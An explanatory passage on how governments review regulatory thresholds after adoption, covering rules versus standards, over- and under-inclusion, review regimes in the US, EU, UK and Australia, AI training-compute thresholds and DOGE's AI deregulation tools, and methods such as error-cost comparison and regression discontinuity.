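# Retrospective review of regulatory thresholds: checking whether rules still achieve their purpose

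## What it means to review a threshold after the fact

A regulatory threshold is a number in a rule that decides who or what the rule covers. Banking laws use total assets, export controls have used the speed of a computer, and several recent laws on artificial intelligence use the amount of computation used to train a model. Each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what lawmakers care about, such as the damage a bank's failure would do, the military usefulness of a machine, or the capabilities of a model. Retrospective review is the official process in which a government evaluates a rule already in force and decides whether to keep, change or repeal it. For a threshold, much of that work is checking whether the proxy still tracks what it stands for, since technology, prices and people's behaviour change while the number stays the same.

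### Why lawmakers write numbers

Legislators could often regulate conduct without setting a number. A traffic law can forbid driving faster than 65 miles an hour or driving faster than is reasonable, and Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses this pair to distinguish rules from standards. The 65-mile limit is a rule because one fact, the driver's speed, settles the outcome. The reasonableness test is a standard because a judge or official must apply a general principle to the weather, the traffic and the road. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets most of its content afterwards, in adjudication. A law that lists the substances factories may not release into the water supply is a rule, while a law against releasing "hazardous" substances is a standard,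 at least until a court has settled which substances those are.

Rules and standards cost money at different stages. As Korobkin explains, a rule is expensive to draft because somebody has to think through many situations in advance, but each later dispute is cheap to resolve. A standard is easy to draft, and the expense comes later, as each case is decided. Rules are therefore most economical where the same question comes up repeatedly. This kind of accounting goes back at least to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* adapted their scheme into a list of what a drafter has to weigh: how well people will comply, how many cases the wording will misclassify, and what the rule costs to write and to apply. Predictability helps with compliance and with the cost of application, since people who can tell in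 advance which side of the line they fall on have less to argue about.

Diver's main example is a 1959 rule that barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting a commercial airliner in the United States. (Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007.) Diver compares it with two imagined alternatives, a ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident and a set of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. Everyone understands the age rule, and airlines can enforce it themselves, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" ban matches the purpose on paper, but officials will interpret it in widely varying ways. The tables might sort pilots accurately but would be laborious to use. On Diver's account, more exact wording replaces the mistakes of the official who applies the law with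 those of the person who drafted it.

Another argument for strict rules is that they limit officials' power. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, imagines a police officer who may measure speeds and issue citations but may not decide which speed is unlawful or who deserves to be let off. An officer told only to ensure safe driving would decide far more. DeCew (1994), reviewing the book in which Schauer set out the full theory, reports the resulting defence, that strict rules make sense where we fear the bias, ignorance or incompetence of decision-makers more than errors in the rule. This seems a serious consideration in deciding which companies must submit to supervision, because an agency that has to apply a number has less room to go easy on a favoured firm.

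### Covering too much and too little

Schauer treats every rule as a generalisation that will fail in some cases. A rule's target group is the set of cases it was meant to cover, identified without using the threshold itself. If a speed limit is meant to prevent dangerous driving, its target group is all dangerous drives, at any speed. Someone who does 70 on an empty, dry, straight road breaks the law without endangering anybody, so the limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases outside the target group. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases inside the target group, because someone who does 60 in thick fog endangers everyone nearby but stays within the law.

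Changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A limit of 75 would stop penalizing the harmless driver on the empty road, but also some drivers who are dangerous at 70. To reduce both errors together, lawmakers have to add another factor, such as the weather, which makes the rule longer and harder to apply.

Officials can also adjust a rule one case at a time, but Schauer notes that extending a rule seems to claim more authority than narrowing it. Few people would object if a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign let in a well-behaved guide dog. Using the same sign to keep out bears and pigs would impose a restriction that nobody wrote down. Schauer adds that this intuition depends on how one ranks the two kinds of official mistake. Still, it helps explain why a regulator may find it easier to grant a waiver to somebody above a threshold than to use designation,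 a decision to cover a particular case that the threshold leaves out, unless the law expressly provides that power.

A threshold can misclassify some cases without having failed. On Schauer's view, as DeCew reports it, over- and under-inclusion are not defects in themselves, but they raise the question of whether to keep or revise the rule. A lawmaker who sets the driving age at sixteen knows that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults will not. A reviewer needs to find out whether misclassifications have become too frequent or too harmful to be justified by the simplicity of the number.

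A threshold can become outdated without any change to its text. Gillette (1997), in *Rules and Reversibility*, gives the example of a 60 mph speed limit that is right when enacted but wrong some years later, when better cars and roads have made 80 safe. The legislature could then amend the limit, but Gillette gives several reasons it may not. Judges who apply a precise rule have little cause to examine the reasons behind it. Groups that benefit from a rule tend to fight harder to keep it than others fight to remove it, partly because people value what they already have more than what they might gain. Those who would benefit from a change are tempted to wait for someone else to campaign for it, especially when the existing rule is imperfect but good enough. Changes in conditions are also likely to go unnoticed if nobody checks for them.

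One response is to avoid numbers where facts change quickly. Korobkin considers a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap the next. A rule that lets manufacturers omit the device is wrong in the second year, whereas a standard requiring whatever precautions justify their cost is right in both. Gillette likewise suggests that a legislature which expects its speed limit to become locked in might do better to require a "reasonable" speed from the start. But Kaplow warns against assuming that standards are subtler than rules, because courts and agencies have limited time, and an open-ended test applied hastily may draw cruder distinctions than a detailed rule. A standard also doesn't help a company that must know its duties before it commits money to a project. Lawmakers may therefore have good reason to prefer a number even in a field that changes quickly,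 provided somebody later checks whether it still works.

### The forecast and the evaluation

Governments study rules before and after adopting them. In an ex ante impact assessment, they forecast the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and consider alternatives. In an ex post evaluation, done after the rule has applied for a time, they study what it caused and whether it still serves its purpose. Both depend on a counterfactual, which is what would happen, or would have happened, without the rule.

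| | Ex ante impact assessment | Ex post evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would this rule cost and achieve, compared with the alternatives? | What did the rule cause, and does it still serve its purpose? |
| Data | Past trends, experience elsewhere, estimates from the firms affected | Records of whom the rule covered, what they spent and what happened |
| Counterfactual | A projection; the world with the rule is a projection too | An estimate; only the world with the rule is on record |
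| Who does the work | Usually the department or agency that proposes the rule | The same agency, an audit office or outside researchers |
| What can still change | Everything, including whether to regulate at all | The number, the exemptions or the rule itself, but not money already spent or harm already done |

A hypothetical speed limit shows the weaknesses of both predicting a rule's effects and reviewing them afterward. Before a region introduces the limit, its analysts take crash rates from other roads, assume that four in five drivers will obey, and predict 20 fewer deaths a year. The prediction comes early enough to change or drop the proposal, but its accuracy depends on the guess about how many drivers will obey. Three years later, deaths have fallen from 100 to 70 a year. Over the same period, deaths on similar roads without a limit fell from 100 to 85 because cars became safer.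 If the two sets of roads would otherwise have followed the same trend, the limit accounts for only 15 of the 30 fewer deaths a year. Analysts can't verify that assumption using crash records from the regulated roads alone.

Forecasting is harder for a threshold because analysts have to predict both how fast the measured quantity will grow, which determines how many cases will cross the line, and whether that quantity will still indicate the same thing. Gillette's 60-mile-an-hour limit fails on the second point because driving at 70 is no longer dangerous. An evaluator can later observe a change that a forecaster could only guess at.

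Evaluation has its own limits. When a rule is meant to prevent rare disasters, ten years without one may mean that the rule worked or that none would have happened anyway. The rule also changes the evidence, because people who want to avoid it may stay just under the threshold, so a count of cases near the threshold no longer shows what they would have done without the rule. An agency that evaluates its own rule knows the data best but also has the most to lose from an unfavorable finding.

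A good forecast makes the later evaluation much easier. If the impact assessment records how many firms or products were expected to exceed the threshold, and why those ones, a reviewer can begin by comparing that forecast with the actual number. If a threshold meant for a dozen cases now covers two hundred, the difference needs explaining, even before anyone has estimated what the rule achieved.

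### What reviewers can ask

Reviewers may test whether the rule had its intended effect. For the pilots' rule, that means finding out whether airlines had fewer accidents than they would have had with older pilots at the controls. Answering this causal question requires a counterfactual.

Reviewers may instead check whether the threshold still selects the target group. Diver describes that group without referring to age, saying that pilots should retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the saving from not having to find and train a replacement. Reviewers can then check how well a retirement age of 60 identifies these pilots. If people stay healthy for longer, the same age limit grounds more and more safe pilots.

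A review may also ask whether the purpose is still worth pursuing. If aircraft flew themselves so reliably that a pilot's health hardly affected the risk, a retirement age would do little for safety, even if it accurately separated fit pilots from unfit ones.

The answers to these questions can differ. The birthday rule might have prevented accidents and still have ended thousands of careers for no reason. A speed limit might identify dangerous drivers very well but change nothing because the fine is too small to notice. Changing the number can fix a poor fit between the threshold and its target group, but it won't help a rule whose duties achieve nothing or whose purpose has lapsed. That fit is the main subject here.

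Reviewing a threshold is difficult because lawmakers chose it as a proxy for something hard to measure, and the reviewer now has to measure that thing. The task is feasible because a reviewer can examine a sample of cases closely every few years and see how often the threshold gives the wrong result, whereas a regulator without a threshold would have to judge every case as it arose.

### Training compute

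Training compute, the proxy in the AI laws, is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The usual estimate is therefore: training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 of several US laws. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben,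 Negele and colleagues, 2025) presents this parameter-based method alongside a hardware-based one, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they sustain. By that method, 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 104 days to train the same model. Complex architectures make the estimate harder. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula.

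Regulators use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to identify general-purpose models that may pose risks of large-scale harm to society, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can calculate this number before training begins. In its brief *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, prefers thresholds tied more directly to capabilities but accepts compute as a useful proxy until such alternatives mature. One reason for caution is that the formula for compute includes the size of the model and the amount of training text, but not the quality of that text or improvements in training methods. Two models with the same count, trained some years apart, may therefore differ a great deal in what they can do.

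## How governments came to review rules already in force, 1978 to 2026

In March 1978, President Jimmy Carter signed *Executive Order 12044* (1978), the first general order requiring American federal agencies to review their existing regulations. Every later administration has run some form of review programme, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have written review into law. Agencies have carried out these duties unevenly, often late or without the data they needed.

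### Presidential orders and a ten-year deadline

Carter told executive agencies to review existing regulations periodically and to choose which ones to examine by considering factors such as complaints, burdens, overlap with other rules, and how far technology or economic conditions had changed since the last evaluation. Before proposing a significant new regulation, the head of an agency also had to confirm that staff had a plan for evaluating it after it took effect.

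The order was due to expire on June 30, 1980, and the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to advise beforehand on whether to continue it. Three days before the deadline, Carter signed *Executive Order 12221* (1980), a single sentence that extended the earlier order to the following April.

That September, the Regulatory Flexibility Act created a narrower statutory duty. Section 610 requires agencies to review, within ten years, each rule that has a significant economic impact on a substantial number of "small entities", meaning small businesses, small local governments and small non-profit bodies. Aldy (2014), in *Learning from Experience*, an assessment of American reviews since 1978, calls the effect of section 610 mixed at best. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal workplace-safety agency reviewed only rules they had expected to burden small firms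 heavily, so rules that turned out to cost those firms far more than forecast never came up for review. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, was harsher in *Lack of information hinders regulatory review*, calling section 610 largely a failure because its terms are vague and agencies face no penalty for ignoring it.

Later presidents mostly relied on short campaigns. In 1992 George H. W. Bush stopped most new rulemaking for 90 days so that staff could review existing rules. Agencies had complained that they lacked time for regular reviews, and some now complained that 90 days was too short to review the important rules. Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which still governs federal rulemaking, required each agency to submit a programme for periodically reviewing its significant regulations. Under George W. Bush, OMB invited the public to nominate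 rules for reform. It received 71 suggestions in 2001 and more than 300 in 2002, and agencies began revising about 100 rules.

The orders themselves contain a threshold that inflation has eroded. Carter required an economic analysis of any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, and Ronald Reagan and Clinton kept that figure. Consumer prices have risen about fivefold since 1978, so the same figure now applies to much smaller rules. Joe Biden doubled it in 2023 and provided for regular adjustment, but Donald Trump rescinded that change in January 2025, restoring the $100 million figure.

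Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563 of January 2011 gave agencies 120 days to produce review plans. The order covered rules that had proved insufficient as well as rules that cost too much, and it allowed agencies to expand rules as well as repeal them. A follow-up order in 2012 returned the emphasis to costs and told agencies to prioritize changes that would reduce costs or paperwork by measurable amounts. By August 2013, 22 agencies had completed nearly 250 actions, more than a third of what they had planned, and over 90 percent of those actions amended regulations. The health department expected its simpler hospital requirements to save $5 billion over five years.

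It is hard to tell how much of this Obama's orders caused. Aldy followed 37 planned actions and found that 25 had led to final rules by September 2014. Only 14 of those rules mentioned the review programme, which suggests that some were already under way when agencies listed them. Aldy also checked the 134 major rules, broadly those above the $100 million threshold, in OMB's annual reports for 2013 and 2014. Of these, eight came out of a retrospective review and none included a plan for future review, which Carter had demanded 36 years earlier.

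Aldy wrote the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. In 1995 the Conference had urged agencies to review their rules systematically, giving priority to those whose purpose or effectiveness had suffered because conditions had changed. Its second recommendation on the subject, *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2014), called for a "culture of retrospective review" and for new rules designed so that they could be evaluated later. A further recommendation, *Learning from Regulatory Experience*, covered how agencies should gather evidence from trying different solutions. Agencies can choose whether to follow these recommendations, because the Conference has no power to enforce them.

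### "Evaluate first" in the European Union

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt them. Since 2013 the Commission has been committed to an "evaluate first" principle, under which its staff are supposed to evaluate an existing law before they prepare the impact assessment for changing it. The Commission's guidelines set five criteria for these evaluations, which could be applied, for example, to a hypothetical directive that requires safety reports from every plant storing more than 50 tonnes of a dangerous chemical.

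Effectiveness is whether the directive reduced accidents. Efficiency is whether the reduction justified the cost of the reports. Relevance is whether the directive still meets a real need. This is the natural place to check the threshold, since new processes may have made 20 tonnes as dangerous as 50 used to be. Coherence is whether the directive fits with other EU policies, for example whether transport law sets its threshold at a different tonnage. EU added value is what the directive achieved beyond what member states would have achieved alone.

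Two large studies provide most of what is known about how often and how well the European Commission evaluates its laws. *Closing the regulatory cycle?* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) found patchy coverage and no clear upward trend in recent years. The Commission evaluated laws mainly where it was legally obliged to. *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission* (van Voorst, 2015) found that by the end of 2012 the Commission had evaluated 33 percent of the major laws adopted between 2000 and 2002. Of 216 evaluations published from 2000 to 2012, about half dealt with a law's effects on society, and the rest covered only matters such as whether member states had put it into national law. About 65 percent combined several research methods, but only 29 percent gave enough detail for others to repeat the study, and only 15 percent justified their methods.

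The European Court of Auditors (2018), in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, examined 133 reviews due between 2013 and 2016 in four departments of the Commission. It judged the formal evaluations well managed on the whole and ahead of what most member states do. But 69 of 85 reviews were late, by a little over a year on average, and the Commission rarely explained why. The auditors also checked 80 completed reviews for data problems and found gaps or weaknesses reported in two thirds of them. Parliament reacted within six months to 17 of 77 reports, and the Council to 27.

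One case in the audit concerns the laboratory test that regulators use to approve new car models, which had stopped being a reliable proxy for pollution on the road. In November 2013 the Commission acknowledged in a review that the test might not represent real driving and that actual emissions could exceed the legal limits. An impact assessment for a new law on vehicle emissions, published two months later, took no account of this finding. In September 2015, almost two years after the review, the "Dieselgate" scandal began when American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognised the test and cut emissions only while it ran. The review couldn't have exposed the fraud, but it had identified the gap between test results and emissions on the road.

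### Review clauses and expiry dates

The Commission evaluates laws mainly when it has to, so much depends on what each law says about its own review. Of 34 EU laws that the Court of Auditors examined from 2014 to 2016, 32 contained a review clause, which requires a review by a set date. The EU's AI Act also has one. The auditors found many of these clauses vague. Some called for a "review" and others for a "report on the implementation and impact", with no common definition of what the Commission had to deliver. The timing was also inconsistent. One law required an evaluation after three years, while another required a simple implementation report after ten. The Commission's guidance advises waiting until three full years of data exist.

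The United Kingdom has a general version of the same device, called the post-implementation review. Under the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, a minister who makes regulations affecting business must either include a review clause or publish a statement explaining why one would be inappropriate. The first report is due within five years, and later ones at intervals of no more than five years. Each report must set out the regulations' objectives, assess how far they have been achieved and whether they remain appropriate, and consider whether a less burdensome rule could achieve them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that surveys how governments regulate, found in an early study of EU members that only the UK systematically compared existing rules with the alternatives.

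Australia goes further and makes rules expire. Under its Legislation Act 2003, most regulations and other instruments made by ministers and agencies expire, or "sunset", on the first April 1 or October 1 that falls ten years or more after they were registered. A department that wants to keep an instrument has to make it again. The Attorney-General can postpone an expiry, or align the dates of related instruments so that one review covers them all. The scheme does not cover Acts of Parliament.

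| Duty | When the review falls due | If nobody carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 610 | Within ten years, for rules that weigh on many small entities | The rule stays in force |
| EU, review clauses | On the date in each law, often four or five years after it applies | The law stays in force |
| UK, 2015 Act | Within five years, then at least every five | The regulations stay in force |
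| Australia, 2003 Act | Before the instrument expires at about ten years | The instrument lapses |

The last column matters most. Inertia of the kind Gillette described keeps an outdated rule in force under a review clause but removes it under sunsetting, so a department that values an instrument has a strong reason to look at it before it expires. But an expiry date can end a useful rule through neglect or political deadlock, and it makes planning harder for firms that invest on the assumption that the rule will last. An official with dozens of instruments about to lapse may also reissue them without thought, much as Carter renewed the 1978 order in one sentence. When a rule containing a threshold lapses, its duties disappear along with the number, which is a clumsy remedy if only the number is wrong.

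To protect the North Atlantic right whale, a United States rule makes vessels of 65 feet or longer slow down in certain waters at certain times of year. The rule originally had an expiry date, but Aldy reports that in 2013 the National Marine Fisheries Service replaced it with a promise to review the rule's costs and benefits within five years. The Service later proposed lowering the threshold to 35 feet because smaller boats were killing whales too, but it withdrew the proposal in January 2025. If the original expiry date had still applied, the whales would have lost protection from the large ships as well.

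Most wealthy countries have no general system of either kind. The OECD's *Ex post evaluation* scores countries from 0 to 4 on how they evaluate primary laws, which are those passed by a legislature. The average was 1.34 in 2024, up from 0.89 ten years earlier. Seven of 38 countries required periodic evaluation of all primary laws, four more required it for all major ones, and 14 had no requirement. Guidance for officials has spread faster than requirements to evaluate laws, from ten countries in 2014 to 26 in 2024.

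### How forecasts compare with results

If nobody reviews a rule, the forecast made before its adoption remains the best official account of what it does. Several studies have tested how reliable these forecasts are. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared agencies' original estimates for twenty-odd rules with later assessments of the actual results. According to Aldy, the agencies had tended to overestimate both total costs and total benefits, but the bias disappeared when these were measured per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed.

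The explanation is largely that the agencies had assumed everyone would comply. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $1 million each and to remove 10 tons of a pollutant each. If only 70 plants comply, the rule costs $70 million instead of $100 million and removes 700 tons instead of 1,000. Both forecast totals were too high, but the forecast cost per ton, $100,000, was correct. The agencies more clearly overestimated costs for rules that let firms choose how to comply, for example by trading pollution permits, probably because firms found cheap methods that no regulator had thought of.

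OMB repeated the exercise in 2005 with 47 rules issued between 1975 and 1996. It also found that agencies overestimated both costs and benefits, but benefits by more, so the rules proved to be worse value than forecast. Harrington then revised the sample and the scoring in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006). According to Aldy, he found across some 60 cases that agencies were more likely to understate the ratio of benefits to costs than to overstate it. It seems unwise to claim a general bias in either direction when a different selection of cases can reverse the result. The samples also aren't random, since they contain only rules that somebody thought worth studying and had the data to study.

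A later study of air bags found that regulators had overestimated how well the bags worked and how many people would have died without them, and had underestimated how many drivers would wear seat belts. All three errors inflated the forecast benefits, but only the first concerned the air bag itself. Similarly, a forecast for a threshold can get the cost per firm right but the number of firms wrong.

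### Self-review, missing data and lost benefits

All these studies suffer from a shortage of evaluations, which critics often attribute to agencies judging their own work. *How Well Do Federal Regulations Actually Work?*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that impartial review is almost impossible because the same agency creates, manages and reviews nearly every rule. Aldy notes that regulators may also fear that revising a rule will look like admitting an error. According to *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, American reviews have almost always taken one rule at a time and left it to the agency that issued it. This may improve the individual rule, but it teaches little about what works across rules and agencies.

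Aldy recommends giving reviews to officials who neither wrote the rule nor enforce it. The European Commission has a Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which can return a weak evaluation for improvement and recruits three of its seven members from outside the Commission. Few governments have even this much oversight, and oversight was the weakest of the four parts of the OECD's score in 2024, at 0.25 out of 1.

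A lack of data is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of independence. *Regulatory policy: what role for retrospective analysis and review?* (Lutter, 2013) compares two American agencies that both review their own rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does so regularly and appears to have the best record in the federal government, while the EPA rarely does. Aldy points out that the highway agency already collects the data that such studies need. When EPA economists tried to establish what five major rules of the 1990s and 2000s had cost, they found that public data were too limited for four of them and had to ask industry experts. The Court of Auditors found a similar gap in Europe, where 29 of 102 laws had no clause requiring member states to monitor the results.

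Many proposed remedies therefore start before a rule takes effect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* recommends that agencies decide in advance which outcomes they will measure and how the rule is supposed to produce them. Aldy adds that an agency can phase a rule in or run a pilot, then compare the firms it covers with those it doesn't yet cover. This work takes money and staff, and agencies have little of either to spare for old rules. Aldy would therefore fully evaluate only a few rules with large effects and use a short checklist for the rest.

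A third complaint is that reviews look for costs and overlook benefits. Morgenstern, in *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation*, describes the usual look-back as cutting paperwork and answering "squeaky-wheel" complaints. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2022* likewise found that EU member states most often evaluate administrative burdens or effects on competition. Reviews focus on costs partly because costs are easier to find. Of the 24 major rules from executive agencies that Aldy tabulated for 2014, 15 had no monetary estimate of benefits, so a reviewer who later considers repealing one of them can put a figure on the savings but not on what the public would lose.

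Thresholds are especially prone to this bias. A firm that is covered needlessly knows what compliance costs and will complain, but people harmed by a firm just below the threshold may never learn that the threshold exists. A review that begins with complaints will therefore tend to find that a threshold covers too many firms, whether or not it also misses some that it should cover.

### Deregulation and AI in 2025 and 2026

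The second Trump administration has made this emphasis on costs explicit. In January 2025 it ordered agencies to repeal ten regulations for each new one. Aldy had criticised a milder idea in 2014, a budget under which an agency must offset the cost of any new rule by removing old ones. If an existing rule costs $100 million a year and brings benefits of $300 million, and a proposed rule costs the same and brings $250 million, the two together leave the public $350 million a year better off. If the agency has to drop the first to adopt the second, the gain falls to $150 million a year. Supporters can answer that agencies seldom remove old rules unless forced to, and the record since 1978 partly supports this. But agencies meet a quota by the number of rules they repeal, so it gives them no reason to choose the rules that have failed.

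Expiry dates also returned in April 2025, when Trump ordered energy and environmental agencies, through Executive Order 14270, to add clauses to many of their rules so that each rule would expire after about a year unless the agency extended it.

Agencies completed 752 deregulatory actions between October 2025 and July 2026 and planned 702 more, a record for the White House's twice-yearly agenda, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. The administration put the total savings at $1.5 trillion. Most of that came from repealing the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, which was the basis for federal climate rules. Liberal groups objected that the figures don't fully count the benefits of the rules. The agenda also covered agencies that used to regulate independently of the White House, days after the Supreme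 Court ruled that the president may dismiss their heads at will.

AI has helped to choose which rules to target. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump created in January 2025, built a tool to search about 200,000 federal regulations for rules that the law no longer requires. DOGE expected to find roughly 100,000. Public Citizen's *WaPo*, which excerpts a Washington Post report on the plan, gives the aim as abolishing half of all federal mandates by January 2026. The 752 actions completed by July fall far short of that, although one action can remove many provisions.

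At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, a DOGE tool named SweetREX labelled each rule "keep, delete, or partial delete". Lawyers then checked the suggestions, and staff decided. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes instructions that made elimination the default and asked staff to explain any disagreement. It is unclear whether the department changed any rule as a result. One department official said the AI had misread the law in several cases, according to the Bosnian newspaper Avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*.

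Those were the models of mid-2025, and newer ones should make fewer such mistakes. A larger limitation is that DOGE asked them whether Congress had required a rule. A program can compare the rule's text with the statute behind it and conclude, perhaps correctly, that Congress never did. But it can't determine from those texts whether the rule prevents harm, or whether a threshold in it still picks out the right cases, because the answer depends on facts outside them. AI could be useful for a different task, such as listing every dollar amount in the federal rulebook that nobody has updated since 1990.

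A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2026 would have OMB run an AI tool over the federal rulebook every year to find outdated or redundant rules. Agencies would decide what to do about those rules, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026). By contrast, the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that the EPA used AI mostly for routine jobs such as scheduling and comparing documents. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former officials warn courts may overturn actions associated with AI.

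The EU is also trying to simplify its laws quickly, and has loosened its procedures to do so. *Better regulation in the EU needs a fresh start*, published in World Commerce Review, lists the simplification efforts of Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission among the significant exceptions to the use of better-regulation tools, which include evaluation. The Commission can therefore propose cutting back a law before anyone has established what it achieved.

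## How evaluators find rules that cover too much or too little

To judge how well a threshold fits its purpose, an evaluator needs to know whether the rule covers each case and whether that case belongs to the target group. The answers sort all cases into four categories.

| | In the target group | Outside the target group |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rule | Correctly covered | Wrong inclusion |
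| Not covered | Miss | Correctly left out |

The cases can be factories, cash payments, banks or AI models. Evaluators can express over-inclusion and under-inclusion as shares:

Wrongly included share = covered non-targets ÷ all covered cases

Missed share = missed targets ÷ all targets

A regulator can usually estimate the wrongly included share by examining the firms on its own list. The missed share is harder to estimate, because somebody has to look for targets among firms the regulator may never have dealt with.

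Comparing two possible thresholds means putting a price on each kind of error:

Total error cost = (cost per wrong inclusion × number of wrong inclusions) + (cost per miss × number of misses)

When a rule covers a firm it shouldn't, it wastes whatever the firm and the regulator spend on applying it. If it leaves out a firm it should cover, the loss is the harm that coverage would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the firm does, since a safety report doesn't stop every accident.

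### One hundred firms and two thresholds

Suppose 100 firms store a dangerous chemical and 20 of them run a serious risk of an accident. A law requires a safety report from every firm that stores more than a certain amount, and each report costs $10,000. Legislators are choosing between thresholds of 50 and 20 tonnes.

| | 50 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 30 | 60 |
| Dangerous firms covered | 14 | 19 |
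| Wrong inclusions | 16 | 41 |
| Misses | 6 | 1 |
| Wrongly included share | 16 ÷ 30 = 53% | 41 ÷ 60 = 68% |
| Missed share | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |
| Total error cost if a miss costs $30,000 | $340,000 | $440,000 |
| Total error cost if a miss costs $100,000 | $760,000 | $510,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 tonnes to 20 adds 25 wrong inclusions, at a total cost of $250,000, and prevents five misses, so the lower threshold is better if a miss costs more than $50,000. It would be the better choice at $100,000 per miss but not at $30,000. The error rates are the same in both cases, so evaluators can't choose a threshold from them alone. The break-even figure helps people who disagree about the threshold see whether they disagree about how many firms it misclassifies or about how bad a miss is.

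### Identifying the target group without the threshold

In this example, somebody had to find out that 20 firms were dangerous. If the evaluator had defined a dangerous firm as one with more than 50 tonnes, the 50-tonne threshold would have had no errors, whatever happened at the plants. The same circularity can be less obvious, for instance when inspectors assume that a plant must be dangerous because the law covers it. Evaluators therefore need evidence about who belongs in the target group that doesn't depend on the rule itself.

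Evaluators can ask a panel of experts to read a file on each plant that omits the plant's legal status, then pick out the plants they would want to supervise. This is fairly cheap and doesn't require waiting for an accident, but the experts may share the mistaken beliefs of the people who set the threshold. Direct tests, such as putting a plant's valves and alarms under pressure, measure the danger itself, but they cost more and reveal only the kinds of failure the testers thought of.

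Accident records are useful because they describe harm that actually happened. But a dangerous plant may have been lucky so far. And if covered plants must report accidents that other plants don't have to, the records make covered plants look more dangerous, relative to the rest, than they are.

To estimate the missed share, inspectors have to visit some plants that the rule leaves out. If they choose 35 of the 70 uncovered plants at random and find three dangerous ones, the best estimate is six among the 70. Small samples are much less informative when dangerous plants are rare. Suppose inspectors visit 60 of 3,000 uncovered plants at random and find no problems. If 5 percent of the 3,000 were dangerous, a sample of 60 would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05), so there could easily be 100 or more dangerous plants left. Inspectors can improve their odds of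 finding dangerous plants by visiting more of the plants where they expect trouble, as long as they allow for this when they scale up the results.

One example is the American rule that banks, casinos and some other businesses must file a report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. By law the reports should be highly useful to investigators, so the target group is the transactions that investigators would want to know about. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that law enforcement agencies used the search portal of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to open about 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold, but it is rough, because an agent may open a report and learn nothing, and some agencies also search copies on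 their own systems.

The audit couldn't do the same for payments under $10,000, because businesses don't normally report them. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes a partial exception near the Mexican border, where cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 1, 2027. FinCEN issued the order to pursue drug cartels, but evaluators could also use the reports to see what the national threshold misses. The reports would probably overstate how much it misses, because FinCEN chose areas where it expected to find money laundering.

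### Comparing cases just above and below the line

The four cells show whom a rule covers, but how much a miss matters depends on what coverage would have achieved. A threshold can help evaluators estimate that counterfactual. A plant with 51 tonnes of a chemical is much like a plant with 49, except that only the first has to file a safety report. If accidents are noticeably rarer just above the threshold than just below it, the rule is a plausible reason.

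Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, describe its three parts: a score for every case, a cutoff, and a rule that assigns the treatment to the cases above the cutoff. The estimated effect is the size of the jump at the cutoff:

Effect at the cutoff = average outcome as the score approaches the cutoff from above − average outcome as it approaches from below

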